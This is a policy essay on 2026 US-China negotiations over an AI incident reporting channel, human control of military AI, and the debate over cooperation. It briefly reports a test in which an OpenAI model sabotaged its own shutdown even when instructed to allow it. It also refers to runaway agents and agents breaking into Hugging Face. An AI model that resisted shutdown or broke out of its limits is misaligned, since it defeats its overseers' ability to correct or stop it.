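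The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts, China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this happened because Beijing treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted specialists to discuss risks.

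After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed the incident channel, a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump sounded less interested. Four days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement, made beside Trump hours later, that AI must always stay under human control.

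Both governments announced the AI incident reporting channel at the end of Xi's visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers it in one sentence. The White House said the next round of talks would take place by November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The two governments need to agree on what counts as an incident if they are to report them, which matters much more than what they call the technology.

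The United States and China have not publicly agreed to such help. On November 10 Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is unclear whether officials also held the November round of talks.

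That meeting added little in writing. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum" rather than "joint" guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same gathering Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. China's official account, reproduced in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor the incident channel. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

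The promise about military decisions comes from Bessent's description of it on television the next day. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These rules differ, because a drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the first but might satisfy the second. China's account contains neither rule, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

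Even a working channel for warnings would fall far short of assistance. A government that receives a warning has not promised to hold its forces back, share what it knows or search its own data centers for copies of the system. A warning is the least demanding kind of help, and the two countries have not yet shown that they can deliver one.

### Red lines and unanswered calls

In September, shortly before the summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published more detailed proposals. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The dialogue's work helps inform official talks, but neither government has publicly endorsed the two scholars' ideas.

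Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and health care. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two countries cannot use the phrase for different amounts of autonomy. Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen understanding show why a definition would be useful.

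A rule about who may order an attack does not stop a system that attacks without orders, but it would change how the victim interprets the attack. If both governments had publicly ruled out autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, such an attack would mean that one of them had either broken its commitment or lost control of a system. To help the victim find out which, Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, on which a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Jiang worries especially about defensive systems that respond automatically. One side's software could react to suspicious activity, the other side could mistake the reaction for an attack, and both could retaliate before anyone had worked out what happened.

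The existing military hotline gives little reason for confidence. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about it. According to AsiaOne, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which she thinks may take days or longer. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

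The Belgrade case is the closer parallel to a runaway American system, because the Americans had made the mistake and wanted to explain it. In 2023 the balloon was Chinese, and the Americans wanted an explanation. The calls failed both times. A new line would fail in the same way unless Beijing let a duty officer acknowledge a warning and pass it on before the leadership had chosen a policy. An unanswered warning still has some value if someone reads it, but until somebody replied, the Americans could not count on Chinese ships keeping their distance or Chinese companies shutting down servers.

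It is also uncertain whether the new channel would cover military systems. Economic officials led the September talks on both sides. In its list of results, China separately said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible," without mentioning AI. A military AI system that got out of control could therefore fall under both arrangements or neither. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for it, so a caller might not know whom to ask for.

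### The case for cooperation

In April 2026 three American researchers went to Shanghai and Beijing to talk about loss of control of AI. Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff, Mark Beall worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, and Karson Elmgren studies China. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they argue that neither country can manage the danger alone and that working together on it "is not a concession." They add that if Americans stay away, the risk will remain and others will write the rules. Kelly also brought a method from intelligence work. The method is to list the signs that would precede a loss of control and watch for them. The three returned convinced that there was a basis for structured talks, but people who attend AI governance conferences are probably more open to the idea than Chinese generals are.

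Beijing might take part without trusting Washington, according to the Center for American Progress. The Communist Party's main interest is staying in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten that. The center thinks the party worries less about Chinese labs, which it believes it controls, than about an American company that rushes out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. This is an inference about Chinese leaders' thinking, but it fits the public record, since the companies that admitted to runaway agents in 2026 were American. On this view, China would help contain an American system to protect itself, which is also why the United States paid to dismantle Soviet silos.

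The center hoped for five results from the September talks. The governments promised one of them, an "AI red phone," and said they would meet again. They did not publish a definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, declare that both sides should share research on controlling AI, or issue a joint statement about loss of control. The center wants the United States to publish such research even if China publishes nothing, because the research could make Chinese models safer too. RAND's warning that safety techniques can have other uses applies here, but this kind of help doesn't need anyone's agreement.

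The center also wants the two countries to discuss slowing AI development, which is much harder. Bessent rejected a pause on September 8, saying the Chinese would not pause. An arrangement for emergencies does not require them to agree on slowing down, because two countries can race each other and still want to know when the other's system has escaped.

### The case against

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge, who works at a defense policy institute in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies, argue that an agreement would constrain the United States but not China. They say American companies would more or less obey because treaties are enforced under American law, while the Chinese Communist Party could sign the same rules and make sure nobody followed them. They compare this with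 Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They think China wants rules because it is behind and could catch up if both sides promised to slow down but only the United States did.

Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspectors could catch cheating, because counting equipment does not show what the models on it are doing. Cooperation may even spread the danger. Under Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology, some of the knowledge and trained people ended up in weapons programs. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and skilled engineers, and they think this could work for up to ten years if properly enforced. They admit that restricted goods get past today's controls, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers containing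 restricted Nvidia chips.

This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits how powerful AI may become, but a weaker one to a warning, which limits nothing and needs no inspectors. If Washington tells Beijing that American drones are out of control, the risk of war falls even if Beijing never gives a similar warning. Unequal compliance could still be a problem. If American companies reported every failure while Chinese companies hid theirs, China would learn a great deal about how American systems break. The two sides could reveal less by reporting only incidents likely to cross a border or look like an attack.

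Denying China chips also does nothing about failures of American AI. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the order in 7 of 100. A model like that in an American data center would be just as dangerous if China had no advanced chips, although it would have fewer places in China to copy itself.

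The Soviet record supports only part of their argument. Congress paid in 1991 despite Moscow's treaty violations, and the program did well where Americans could see the results. A partner's dishonesty is a good reason to choose carefully what to cooperate on. With AI, this caution favors actions whose results each country can observe on its own networks.

### What Chinese experts would accept

Chinese scholars who favor cooperation have proposed much less than technical help with military systems. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua's security center, Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear and other strategic forces are too sensitive for either country to open up soon. Sun would build on the 2024 promise "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation."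 The next steps would be to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then to extend it to other strategic weapons. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries need to agree on which uses are acceptable.

Sun is more hopeful about the alert system. Sun told Lim and Kok that it requires the two sides only to recognize that they share certain vulnerabilities, not to trust each other. Xiao Qian, a colleague at the same center, wants confidence-building measures for military AI and stronger channels for major AI incidents. Fudan University (2026) also calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

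These scholars work at universities that hold regular discussions with Americans, but Chinese state media and commentators are more suspicious. In July they said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected more American restrictions whatever happened. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions, which the Center for American Progress quotes. The Americans would have to distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and show that any rules applied equally to their own companies.

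China can point to recent American policy when it says safety may be a pretext. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by harvesting their answers, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. Each side suspects the other would use safety cooperation to win the competition, so it is hard to imagine either one showing the other how a military model works.

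### How the politics differ from 1991

According to China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi that both their countries were very strong. No American president could have said that about the Soviet Union in December 1991, which had asked for help because it could not afford to dismantle its own warheads. The United States and China can both afford to guard their data centers and hire engineers. Either would also be embarrassed, and might look vulnerable, if it told the other that it had lost control of a military system. Either would probably ask for help only during an emergency, when there would be no time to negotiate terms.

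Neither country has an obvious reason to pay for such help. In 1991 American money was meant to destroy weapons that threatened the United States. Money for a Chinese military AI system would fix a weapon that China intended to keep and might one day use against American forces. Critics of the Nunn-Lugar program worried that the aid would free Russian money for new missiles. Aid for military AI would improve the weapon directly, which would make it hard for a senator to justify voting for it.

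Congress pushed the 1991 program on a reluctant White House. In 2026 the administration is conducting the talks, while some members of Congress want tighter limits on what American companies can sell to China. A president can probably open a hotline without asking Congress, but would struggle to send engineers or money for long without its support.

In 1991 governments owned all the weapons, but private companies now own many of the models and data centers that a military system might use. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, doubts that an alert system would reduce competition much, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. Lim and Kok add that the plans leave out the private sector. This is also a practical problem, because a government cannot pass on a warning until a company reports the incident, and OpenAI was slow to report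 the Medicare breach.

Some company leaders would welcome more reporting. According to Roytburg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council on September 23 for a worldwide alert system, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reports. Amodei wanted countries to begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The companies would presumably be less willing to let a foreign government examine their models.

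The equality between the two countries does make agreement easier in one respect, because neither would be cast as the needy recipient, as Russia was. Each could receive help in one emergency and give it in the next. Both governments already describe their relationship as fair and reciprocal. China's list of results from the September visit includes "respect, fairness, and reciprocity," and the full title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same visit describes the relationship as "fair and reciprocal."

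A shock can also speed up diplomacy. Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar law less than four months after the Moscow coup, and the United States and China agreed on their incident channel about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the Nunn-Lugar program soon gained defenders in the Russian ministries whose projects depended on it. The incident channel is a telephone line that funds no projects and employs hardly anyone, so few people in either capital would lose much if relations worsened and calls went unanswered.
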